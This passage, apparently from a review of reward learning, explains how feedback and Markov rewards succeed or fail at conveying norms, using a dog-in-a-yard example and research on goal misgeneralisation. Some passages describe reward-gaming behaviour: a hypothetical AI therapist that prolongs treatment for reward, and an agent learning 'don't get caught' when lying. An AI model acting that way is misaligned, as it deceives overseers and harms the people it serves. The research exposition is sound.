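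MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trial shows that the method works on a real robot, but the trainer was one of the researchers, so it remains untested here with novices.

They also showed how praise can make TAMER, which acts on its predictions of feedback, unlearn a behaviour. The trainer gave many quick rewards when the robot stayed still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was less than TAMER had predicted for staying still and lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback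 makes the rewarded action more likely.

The same concern applies to automatic feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any shaping signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. Many automatic signals are defined this way, including those that encourage exploration.

However, Shah and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a worse policy when the trainer's feedback is a reward or a policy match, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, an agent can go left to collect 4 and then 10, or right to collect 10 and then nothing. With γ at 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH learns to go left because it counts the total for left as 14. Going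 left is better only when γ is above 0.6.

E-COACH, a corrected version of COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. On a 10 by 10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages. If the discount is steep, the correction leaves later feedback with little effect. With γ at 0.9, a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds would, after two seconds, give feedback less than a five-hundredth of its initial weight.

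Shah and colleagues also offer a proof that E-COACH learns the target policy from policy-match feedback. The proof assumes that an agent following the target policy earns 1 at every step forever. That assumption fails in the example of the dog's yard, where entering the house ends the treats and pacing earns the dog more than going home.

### When teacher and learner weigh the future differently

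A teacher who judges a step by its long-term consequences may also assume the wrong discount factor for the learner. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) simulated this on a 5-by-10 grid in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. The agent had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms, which were marked by colour. It estimated a reward for each of five colours from the feedback, then planned a route with its own discount factor.

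One simulated teacher gave advantage feedback, judging the agent's current policy by its distant consequences. Agents with a high γ learned to reach the goal but often broke the rule about prohibited rooms. Agents with a low γ seldom broke the rule but hardly ever reached the goal, so neither group did what the teacher wanted. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher, who commented on distant consequences, and the agent, which took each comment to be about the immediate consequence of its last action. In the dog's yard, the praise of 0.86 for crossing only one bed could similarly teach such an agent that beds are good.

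Agents did better with a different teacher, which judged only the latest action, assumed that the agent would behave perfectly from then on, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. Agents with a high γ reached the goal and kept violations low. Short-sighted agents still reached it less often, but they broke the rule no more often than the others.

The two teachers also differed in whether they considered the agent's current policy and whether they penalised violations separately, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most or whether short-sighted feedback is better in general. The penalty alone could explain much of the improvement, since it stops progress towards the goal from compensating for a violation.

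Hsiung and colleagues also let the second teacher sometimes name the correct action (instruction) instead of scoring the agent's choice (evaluation). More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the agent reach the goal more often. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. All the teachers were programs, so people might mix the two differently.

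### Means that an agent treats as ends

An evaluator who praises progress is praising a means to something else, and an agent that adopts the evaluator's values can go wrong by treating that means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, introduce this problem with an example in which an AI assistant observes Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but it should look for healthier ice cream if she loves ice cream and chooses vegetables for her health.

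They show how much damage a small confusion can do in a world with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the goal.
- In the goal state, the reward is a large number M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The best the agent can do is keep going round, which takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent has learned a slightly wrong reward, which gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1 because people approve of being there. Under the learned reward, staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step, while going round earns 21 / 102, or about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the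 worst possible result. A learned reward of 0.2 for the instrumental state would have been enough to keep it there.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion, β, by a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V, which gives each state's long-run prospects:

learned reward = (1 − β) r + βV

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck in the instrumental state once β exceeds about 0.06. The theorem covers every β above zero, so even slight confusion makes the agent stay there if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

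This confusion can arise from a standard way of learning rewards, from evaluators' choices between two short clips of behaviour. An evaluator may consider where each clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it, but the usual reward model assumes that only the rewards within the clip count. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state and take into account where each step leaves the agent, and the comparisons connect all the states, then the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons won't help. With ε at 0.01, the agent gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

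The failure depends on the agent being able to return often to a state that is valuable only as a step towards the states people want for their own sake, but not to those states themselves. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because it got reward for being near the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A short period without handwashing is a step towards recovery, but recovery ends the treatment. A therapist that gets reward for each short period could keep producing them and never cure the patient. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real settings.

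Rewarding the advantage of an ideal policy would avoid the problem in principle. In the dog's yard, every correct step would earn 0 and stepping back from the door would earn −0.19, so the dog would gain nothing by pacing. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that learned only an approximation of this advantage did poorly in tasks that end. Small positive errors on repeated steps can add up and make pacing rewarding again.

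### What the evaluator believes about the agent

To judge a step by where it leads, an evaluator has to guess what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) argues that people's preferences therefore depend on what they think the agent is capable of. Suppose an agent can take a short route along a cliff or a safe detour. If completing the short route is worth 1, falling is worth −10 and the detour is worth 0.5, the short route is better only for an agent that falls less than about 4.5% of the time. Two evaluators who want the same thing can disagree about the route because one of them thinks the agent is less likely to fall.

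Dandekar confirmed in a study that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can influence those beliefs. So a change in people's preferences doesn't necessarily mean that they want something different.

Dandekar also derives a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be, based on the gap between the evaluator's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. In simulations, evaluators were often mistaken to assume that the agent would act optimally. A practical response is to show evaluators what the agent can currently do before asking them to judge it.

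Evaluators can also be wrong about what the agent has done. In one simulation, people rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only hovering between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. If a developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the praise is good evidence that grasping is desirable.

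The model represents behaviour as a set of features and treats an evaluator's score as the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to a piece of code that looks valid but contains a security flaw the evaluator has missed. If other examples show that validity is worth 1, ordinary reward learning would assign the flaw a value of 0. A developer who knows that the evaluator missed the flaw would draw no conclusion about flaws from this score. If the evaluator then spots a flaw in another valid program and gives that program −3, the developer can work out that a flaw is worth −4 and correct the first score from 1 to −3.

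Lang and Forré prove that this kind of correction works whenever the features of every possible behaviour are combinations of the features that evaluators perceived in the examples they judged. If no evaluator notices a security flaw, the feedback is compatible with assigning flaws any value, including a positive one. The developer also has to know what the evaluators believed. Lang and Forré suggest estimating this from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but have not yet tested it with people.

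## Norms that no step-by-step reward can express

The failures so far came from the owner's numbers or from how the dog used them. Some norms cannot be expressed by any assignment of numbers to single steps, so training would fail to teach them even if the owner chose every number perfectly and the dog maximised its return perfectly.

Abel and colleagues separate a task from the reward that conveys it by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and looks for a reward that will get Bob, a reward-maximising agent, to do it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the reward to a sentence and Alice's preferences among policies to its meaning. Two rewards can mean the same thing, just as two sentences can. For example, a pet owner who doubles every treat and every scolding doesn't change which policies are best. But some preferences among policies can't be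 expressed by any reward.

### Three kinds of task

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues consider three kinds and judge each by the return from the start state:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if all the acceptable policies share the highest return and every other policy gets less.
- An ordering of policies. The owner might rank walking the path first, lying down on the first tile second and trampling the beds last. A reward expresses the ordering if the policies' returns come out in the same order. The ordering can be partial, which means that it may leave some pairs unranked.
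- An ordering of trajectories with a fixed number of steps. A reward expresses it if the returns of the individual walks come out in the same order.

A set of acceptable policies is the simplest ordering of policies, with only two ranks.

### A norm with two acceptable policies

Suppose a dog and its owner walk a circular route. On every round they meet one neighbour at the gate and then another at the bridge, and the dog can pass each on the left (L) or right (R). This gives two states, two actions and four policies: LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the side at the gate and the second is the side at the bridge. Suppose the norm is "act differently in the two states", so LR and RL are acceptable and LL and RR are forbidden.

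A policy is optimal if, in every state it reaches, it picks an action with the highest value Q. The proof that no Markov reward expresses this norm takes four steps:

1. If LR is optimal, then L has the highest value at the gate and R has the highest value at the bridge.
2. If RL is optimal, then R has the highest value at the gate and L has the highest value at the bridge.
3. If both are optimal, L and R therefore tie at the gate, and they also tie at the bridge.
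4. LL and RR then pick a highest-valued action in each state too, so they are also optimal.

Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes all four optimal, which gives the dog no reason to follow the norm.

The same proof covers "always pass on the same side", which allows LL and RR, because swapping the names of left and right at the bridge turns one norm into the other. Norms of this kind are ordinary. For example, a country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone keeps to one side. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep to it.

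The difficulty is that a Markov reward gives the dog the same amount for passing on the left at the bridge, whatever it did at the gate. Let g be the reward at the gate and b the reward at the bridge. Over one round, the returns of the two policies that keep to one side add up to

(g_L + γb_L) + (g_R + γb_R)

and the returns of the two that switch sides add up to

(g_L + γb_R) + (g_R + γb_L)

These sums are equal, so LL and RR can't both be better than both LR and RL. Further rounds multiply all four returns by the same factor, so they don't change this result.

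Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. The two-state example proves this for all three. They also show that Alice can't make the task in this example expressible by choosing a different discount factor or changing where the actions lead.

Another counterexample involves a state that the dog never reaches. If the norm specifies what the dog should do there, no reward can express that norm, because two policies that differ only in that state have the same return from the start state.

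### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward for a given environment and task, or shows that there isn't one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, counting later occasions for less according to γ. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.
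2. List the "fringe", which consists of the forbidden policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every fringe policy to fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
4. Look for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If the largest ε is above zero, the rewards express the norm. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

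For "always pass on the same side", the fringe is LR and RL. Each must have a return ε below the common return of LL and RR, so the sum of their returns must be 2ε below the sum for LL and RR. But the two sums are equal, so ε can't be above zero, and the method correctly outputs that no reward expresses the norm.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing one state's action at a time. If a forbidden policy were at least as good as an acceptable one, a chain of such improvements would lead from the forbidden policy to an optimal one and would have to cross the fringe on the way. In the dog's yard, the method compares the 72 policies in which the dog walks the path with 432 fringe policies instead of all 2,520 forbidden ones.

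The same reasoning gives a quick test. A reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through a forbidden policy. If the dog meets ten neighbours in ten places, getting from "always left" to "always right" takes ten changes. All nine policies in between mix the two sides, which the norm forbids, so no reward can express it.

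The method runs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and for a rule like "keep off the beds" in a large garden, that list can be enormous. The method also requires that rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can only be 0 or 1, the problem for orderings of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

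To see how often tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and ran the method on 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger, and most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived examples, but the experiments don't measure how common they are in practice, because people don't choose their norms at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

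A second experiment used the method to design a reward for a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's steps sometimes slipped sideways. The norm allowed two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, Q-learning soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

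Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three classes of task that people often care about. They require a reward to rank all policies, including those that choose actions at random, as the evaluator does.

An evaluator with several aims can write a separate reward for each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the evaluator ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate returns. Except in trivial cases, as when the aims never conflict, a single reward therefore cannot express natural rules such as putting one aim strictly before another, judging a policy by the aim it serves worst, counting how many aims reach a required level, or pursuing one aim only after another has reached its level.

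For example, an owner may put keeping the dog off the beds ahead of any gain in speed. In the yard, the dog that went straight home earned 0.73, and the one that turned back once earned 0.59. Suppose the fast dog slips onto a bed once in a thousand walks and the slow dog never does. The owner prefers the slow dog, but the reward ranks it higher only if a slip lowers the return by more than about 139. If the fast dog slips once in ten thousand walks, a slip must lower the return by more than about 1,385. Whatever penalty the owner chooses, the reward will rank the fast dog higher if its risk of slipping is small enough.

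Risk aversion causes a different problem. An evaluator may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying to the total a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain option then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But this makes a step's value depend on what came before. Ignoring discounting, a reward of 4 adds 2 to the score of an agent that has nothing, and only 0.83 to the score of one that already has 4. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard risk-averse functions over all conceivable trajectories. A Markov reward can work in a particular environment where each state reveals the whole past, but the designer then has to know that environment in detail.

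The third class concerns what must remain possible. For instance, "always be able to return to the start" forbids the agent from entering a place with no way back, but doesn't require it to go back. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, the owner could penalise the dog for going through a gate that locks behind it. In a yard where the same gate opens both ways, this penalty would forbid something harmless. To set the right penalties, the owner has to work out in advance which places have no way back, and reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody knows the environment that well.

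Abel and colleagues found a related problem with ordinary sets of policies. A task can be expressible with a different reward in each of two environments, even though no single reward expresses it in both. Their proof covers rewards that depend only on the state.

Reinforcement learning can still handle many of these tasks if engineers change the objective. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms for ranked aims, thresholds, risk aversion and some tasks that require something to remain possible. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of representing goals and list eight as more expressive than Markov reward. They attribute much of the appeal of Markov rewards to how easily algorithms can compute values from them.

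### Asking the reward to do less

These results set a demanding standard for expressing a norm. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy fixes one action for each state. The designer can give 0 for every step the policy would take and −1 for every other step. So the owner who wants the dog to keep to one side can choose the left.

This replaces the norm with a stricter one, and the reward can then misrank dogs that haven't learned perfectly. Over ten meetings without discounting, a dog that always passes on the left earns 0. A dog that switches sides at random averages −5, and one that always passes on the right earns −10, although it complies perfectly with the original norm. Skalse and Abate ask for a correct ranking of all policies because an agent in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

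Abel and colleagues also consider a more moderate concession, in which acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every forbidden policy. Suppose a robot gardener goes through two gates in turn and must close at least one to keep the dog in. Under the original condition, no reward expresses this, because if closing only the first gate and closing only the second are both optimal, leaving both open is optimal too. Under the weaker condition, the owner can give a reward of 1 for each closed gate. With γ at 0.9, closing both gates returns 1.9, closing only the first returns 1, closing only the second returns 0.9, and closing neither returns 0.

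In the random experiments, this condition made many more sets expressible. But the reward now contains a preference the owner doesn't have, and a robot that maximises it will close both gates every time, even if this wastes effort. The condition also doesn't make "always pass on the same side" expressible, because the equal sums rule out any reward that ranks both acceptable policies above both forbidden ones.

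### Giving the agent a memory

The dog could follow the norm if its state included the side on which it last passed someone. The owner can then give −1 whenever the dog changes sides and 0 otherwise. Always passing on the left returns 0, always passing on the right returns 0, and every walk that mixes the two returns less. The reward is Markov again, because everything it depends on is now part of the state. (Giving +1 for each consistent pass would also separate the policies, but a dog that could choose its own route might then go looking for neighbours to pass.)

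The memory needs to hold only what the norm depends on. One bit is enough here, whereas a record of every pass would have 1,024 possible values after ten meetings. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that storing the full history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length. The paper needs only one extra number per objective for the problem it studies, which is combining objectives with different discount factors.

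Many everyday norms depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and serving food only with hands that have stayed clean since the last wash. An agent that treats such rewards as Markov will behave suboptimally. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an earlier paper on planning, describes an algorithm that turns a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent Markov one.

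A common way to build the memory today is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define as a device with a finite number of internal states. After each step, a labelling function reports which relevant events have just happened. The machine then moves to its next state and determines the reward. For the dog, it needs three states:

| Machine state | Dog passes on the left | Dog passes on the right |
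|---|---|---|
| Nobody met yet | 0, go to "last left" | 0, go to "last right" |
| Last left | 0, stay | −1, go to "last right" |
| Last right | −1, go to "last left" | 0, stay |

The agent chooses its action based on both the environment state and the machine state, and ordinary Q-learning works on these pairs without modification. The agent can also learn from each step as if the machine had been in any of its other states. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking decorations. If it reaches the office before it has coffee, it gets no reward, but it can still learn the route for when it does have coffee.

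Reward machines can express some norms about order, conditions and repetition that step-by-step rewards can't, as long as a fixed number of internal states can track them. They can't express "pass as many people on the left as on the right" when a walk can be any length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. A standard reward machine also gives a fixed reward for each transition, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the design to cover rewards that vary at random.

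The evaluator also has to do more work. The labelling function is a grounding, and if it mistakes left for right once, the machine will penalise the dog's next correct pass. The designer must also decide what follows a violation. With the machine above, a dog that has strayed to the right earns the most reward by staying there, so an owner who wants it to return to its old side must add a rule for correcting violations.

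### When a Markov reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward can represent an evaluator's preferences between histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences also cover gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

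| Condition | What it requires | A norm that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other | "Be just and merciful", if the evaluator can't compare the two virtues |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | "Take the prettier route unless it is over a minute longer" |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better | "Be quick, but cross the lawn on at most half of your trips" |
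| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | "Safety first, whatever the cost" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Always pass on the same side" |

The lawn norm violates independence. A robot that always crosses the lawn is worse than one that never does, but a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two complies with the norm and is faster than one that never crosses. So mixing "always cross" and "never cross" each equally with "never cross" reverses their order.

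The fifth condition is new in Bowling and colleagues' paper. It generalises a simpler condition called memorylessness, from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). Memorylessness means that if two futures begin with the same step, that step doesn't affect which is better. For the dog, the two futures are passing the next neighbour on the left and passing on the right, and the better one is whichever side matches the previous pass. Multiplying the same difference in value between these futures by a factor that is never negative can't make it positive after a left pass and negative after a right pass.

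If the preferences meet only the first four conditions, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. A norm that breaks only the fifth condition can therefore be expressed as a reward if the agent has enough memory. This includes the norm of the risk-averse evaluator who takes the square root of the total, since the agent can keep track of that total and of the time elapsed.

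Memory doesn't help with "safety first", because this norm breaks continuity. Any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option, so no gamble between a good outcome and disaster can be as good as a safe option in between. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such preferences need a reward with two parts. The agent compares policies on the first part, safety, and considers the second only when they tie. Optimal policies for these rewards, unlike those under constraints on averages such as the lawn norm, keep many of the useful properties that optimal policies have under ordinary rewards. But the agent will give up any amount of the second part for the slightest gain in safety, so if every step carried a one-in-a-million risk of slipping onto a bed, a dog with this reward would never leave its first tile.

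Norms about what must remain possible don't fit Bowling and colleagues' framework directly, because its preferences are about what happens, not what could have happened. The framework allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than the single γ in the dog's yard.

When all five conditions hold, an efficient algorithm from Bowling and colleagues constructs the reward and the discount factors from the evaluator's preferences. They have formalised the main theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker. For each outcome between the best and the worst, the evaluator has to give the odds at which a gamble between those two would be exactly as good. Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, but their theorem assumes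 that an evaluator can state those goals consistently.

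## Why the same rewarded behaviour can teach different norms

Suppose a reward can express the norm, the owner gives the right feedback on every step, and the dog treats that feedback as evidence about the norm. The dog can still learn the wrong norm, because several norms may be consistent with all the feedback it receives in training.

In the training yard, the path is grey, the flowerbeds are brown, and the path leads to the house. The dog walks up, up, right, right and gets a treat for each step. The owner means "keep to the path", but the treats are equally consistent with "keep to grey tiles" and "head for the house". In a yard where someone has covered the flowerbeds with grey slate, only "keep to the path" forbids a shortcut across the beds.

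### Why more training walks don't help

The action-signalling learner described earlier can apply Bayes' rule to norms as well as to policies. After the history h of steps and feedback, it gives norm n the probability

P(n | h) = P(n) × P(h | n) / Σₘ P(m) × P(h | m)

The sum runs over all the norms the learner considers.

Let the dog's priors be 0.5 for "keep to the path", 0.3 for "keep to grey tiles" and 0.2 for "head for the house". All three norms approve of every step along the path, so the treats for one walk have the same likelihood L under each. After k walks, the probability of "keep to the path" is

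0.5 Lᵏ / (0.5 Lᵏ + 0.3 Lᵏ + 0.2 Lᵏ) = 0.5

The factor Lᵏ cancels, whatever the number of walks. Training rules out norms that forbid the walk, such as "stay on the first tile", but doesn't change the odds among those that permit it. In the yard with grey beds, the dog will assign probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to the beds being permitted, as it would have before training.

Suppose the dog cuts across a grey bed there and the owner scolds it for that step. As before, a full scolding has a likelihood of 0.88 if the step was wrong and 0.12 if it was right.

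| Evidence so far | Keep to the path | Keep to grey tiles | Head for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A thousand walks along the grey path | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same, then one scolding on a grey bed | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| The same, then a second scolding | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The dog learns which norm is meant only from steps that some norms permit and others forbid. The scoldings leave the odds between "keep to grey tiles" and "head for the house" at 3 to 2, because both norms permit the shortcut. A red brick path would distinguish them. The new yard doesn't help if the dog keeps to the path there, since all three norms permit that walk.

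This result assumes that the dog chose the walk and the owner merely approved. If the owner chose the route as a demonstration, the choice is also evidence. "Head for the house" permits all six of the four-step routes to the house, while the other two norms permit only one. After one demonstration, a learner that assumes the owner picked at random among the permitted routes would assign probabilities of 0.60 to "keep to the path", 0.36 to "keep to grey tiles" and 0.04 to "head for the house". But the odds between the first two would stay at 5 to 3, however often the owner repeated the demonstration.

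Faulty feedback can make matters worse by favouring the wrong norm. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay about training future AI systems, points out that punishing lies looks the same as punishing only the lies that get caught. If an evaluator also unknowingly praises some lies, each mistake makes the agent more likely to learn "don't get caught". The essay distinguishes such wrong rewards from cases where the reward was right but the goal generalised wrongly.

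*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the corresponding problem in neural networks, where two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training finds depends on the network's inductive biases (the solutions it tends towards) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. The inductive biases act as the prior, since the network doesn't list norms and calculate their probabilities.

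### Agents that kept their skill but not their goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

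An agent that runs to the end could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the agent had two parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated future reward, and the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The same rewards had taught the two parts different goals, and neither was the intended one.

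This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, defines it as a case where the agent behaves as if it were maximising some other reward in both training and the new setting, but this behaviour would maximise the intended reward only in training. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything.

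An agent that stays capable can do more harm than one that stops working. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its rewards. It would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1 by doing nothing.

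An agent can also fail to learn from necessary evidence in its training data. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields to protect itself. Only apples earned reward. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

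### How many distinguishing cases training needs

A single scolding was enough to change the Bayesian dog's mind, but ordinary reward training may need many cases in which the two goals conflict. It selects for a high average return, and a mistake in a rare situation hardly affects the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this. The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the goals conflict in a share α of the training cases, and α is no greater than ε, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can be among the acceptable results.

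For example, suppose one training yard in 200 has grey flowerbeds. A dog that follows "keep to grey tiles" loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of these yards, or at most 0.005 on average across all yards. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop while the dog still follows this rule. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does still depends on the learner's leanings.

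In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In another version, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating them in about 1% of the mazes was enough to keep the mouse from learning to go to the dish instead, so a percentage that works for one task may be too low for another.

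Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose training cases by regret, the gap between the agent's return in a case and the best possible return there. A second program, the adversary, searches for cases with high regret and trains the agent on them. A dog that follows "keep to grey tiles" has no regret in the original yard but high regret in a yard where it tramples grey flowerbeds, so the adversary will present more yards like that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's average return will be within ε of the best for any mix of the available cases.

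In practice, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. The most powerful adversary, which could edit mazes and calculate regret exactly, prevented the failure in all three test environments even when only one training case in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. But when the same adversary used regret estimated from the agent's own results, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complex game of keys and chests.

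The method also assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing cases and that the reward is correct in them. An owner who has never thought about slate on flowerbeds may not know whether to scold the dog. The adversary can find a case that the owner's norm doesn't cover, but it can't determine what the norm should be there.

### Where an agent's leanings come from

If an agent's leanings decide which norm it learns, it would help to know them in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour.

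In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a larger study. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the strength of this tendency depended on the particular features, with crosses having the most influence and black the least. We therefore can't assume that agents generally prefer either colour or shape.

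The agents' choices were nevertheless consistent, although nothing in the training had required this. Brown and Young scored every object using some of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often.

They also built a model of how these preferences form, in which each feature has a salience, s, that determines how quickly the agent comes to value it. In the simplest version, with all values starting at zero, an object that shares only the goal's shape gets this fraction of the goal's value:

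s²(shape) / [s²(shape) + s²(colour)]

If shape is twice as salient as colour, an object with the right shape but the wrong colour gets 0.8 of the value, and one with the right colour but the wrong shape gets 0.2, even though both features earned the same reward in training. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another, and this model fitted the results better.

Earlier training also shapes these leanings. After learning a second goal, agents still valued features found only in the first. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. A dog that has learned to follow grey tiles in one yard may therefore learn little about paths in the next. However, a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used only one type of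 network and trained each agent once.

### Language models: when a lesson applies and what it covers

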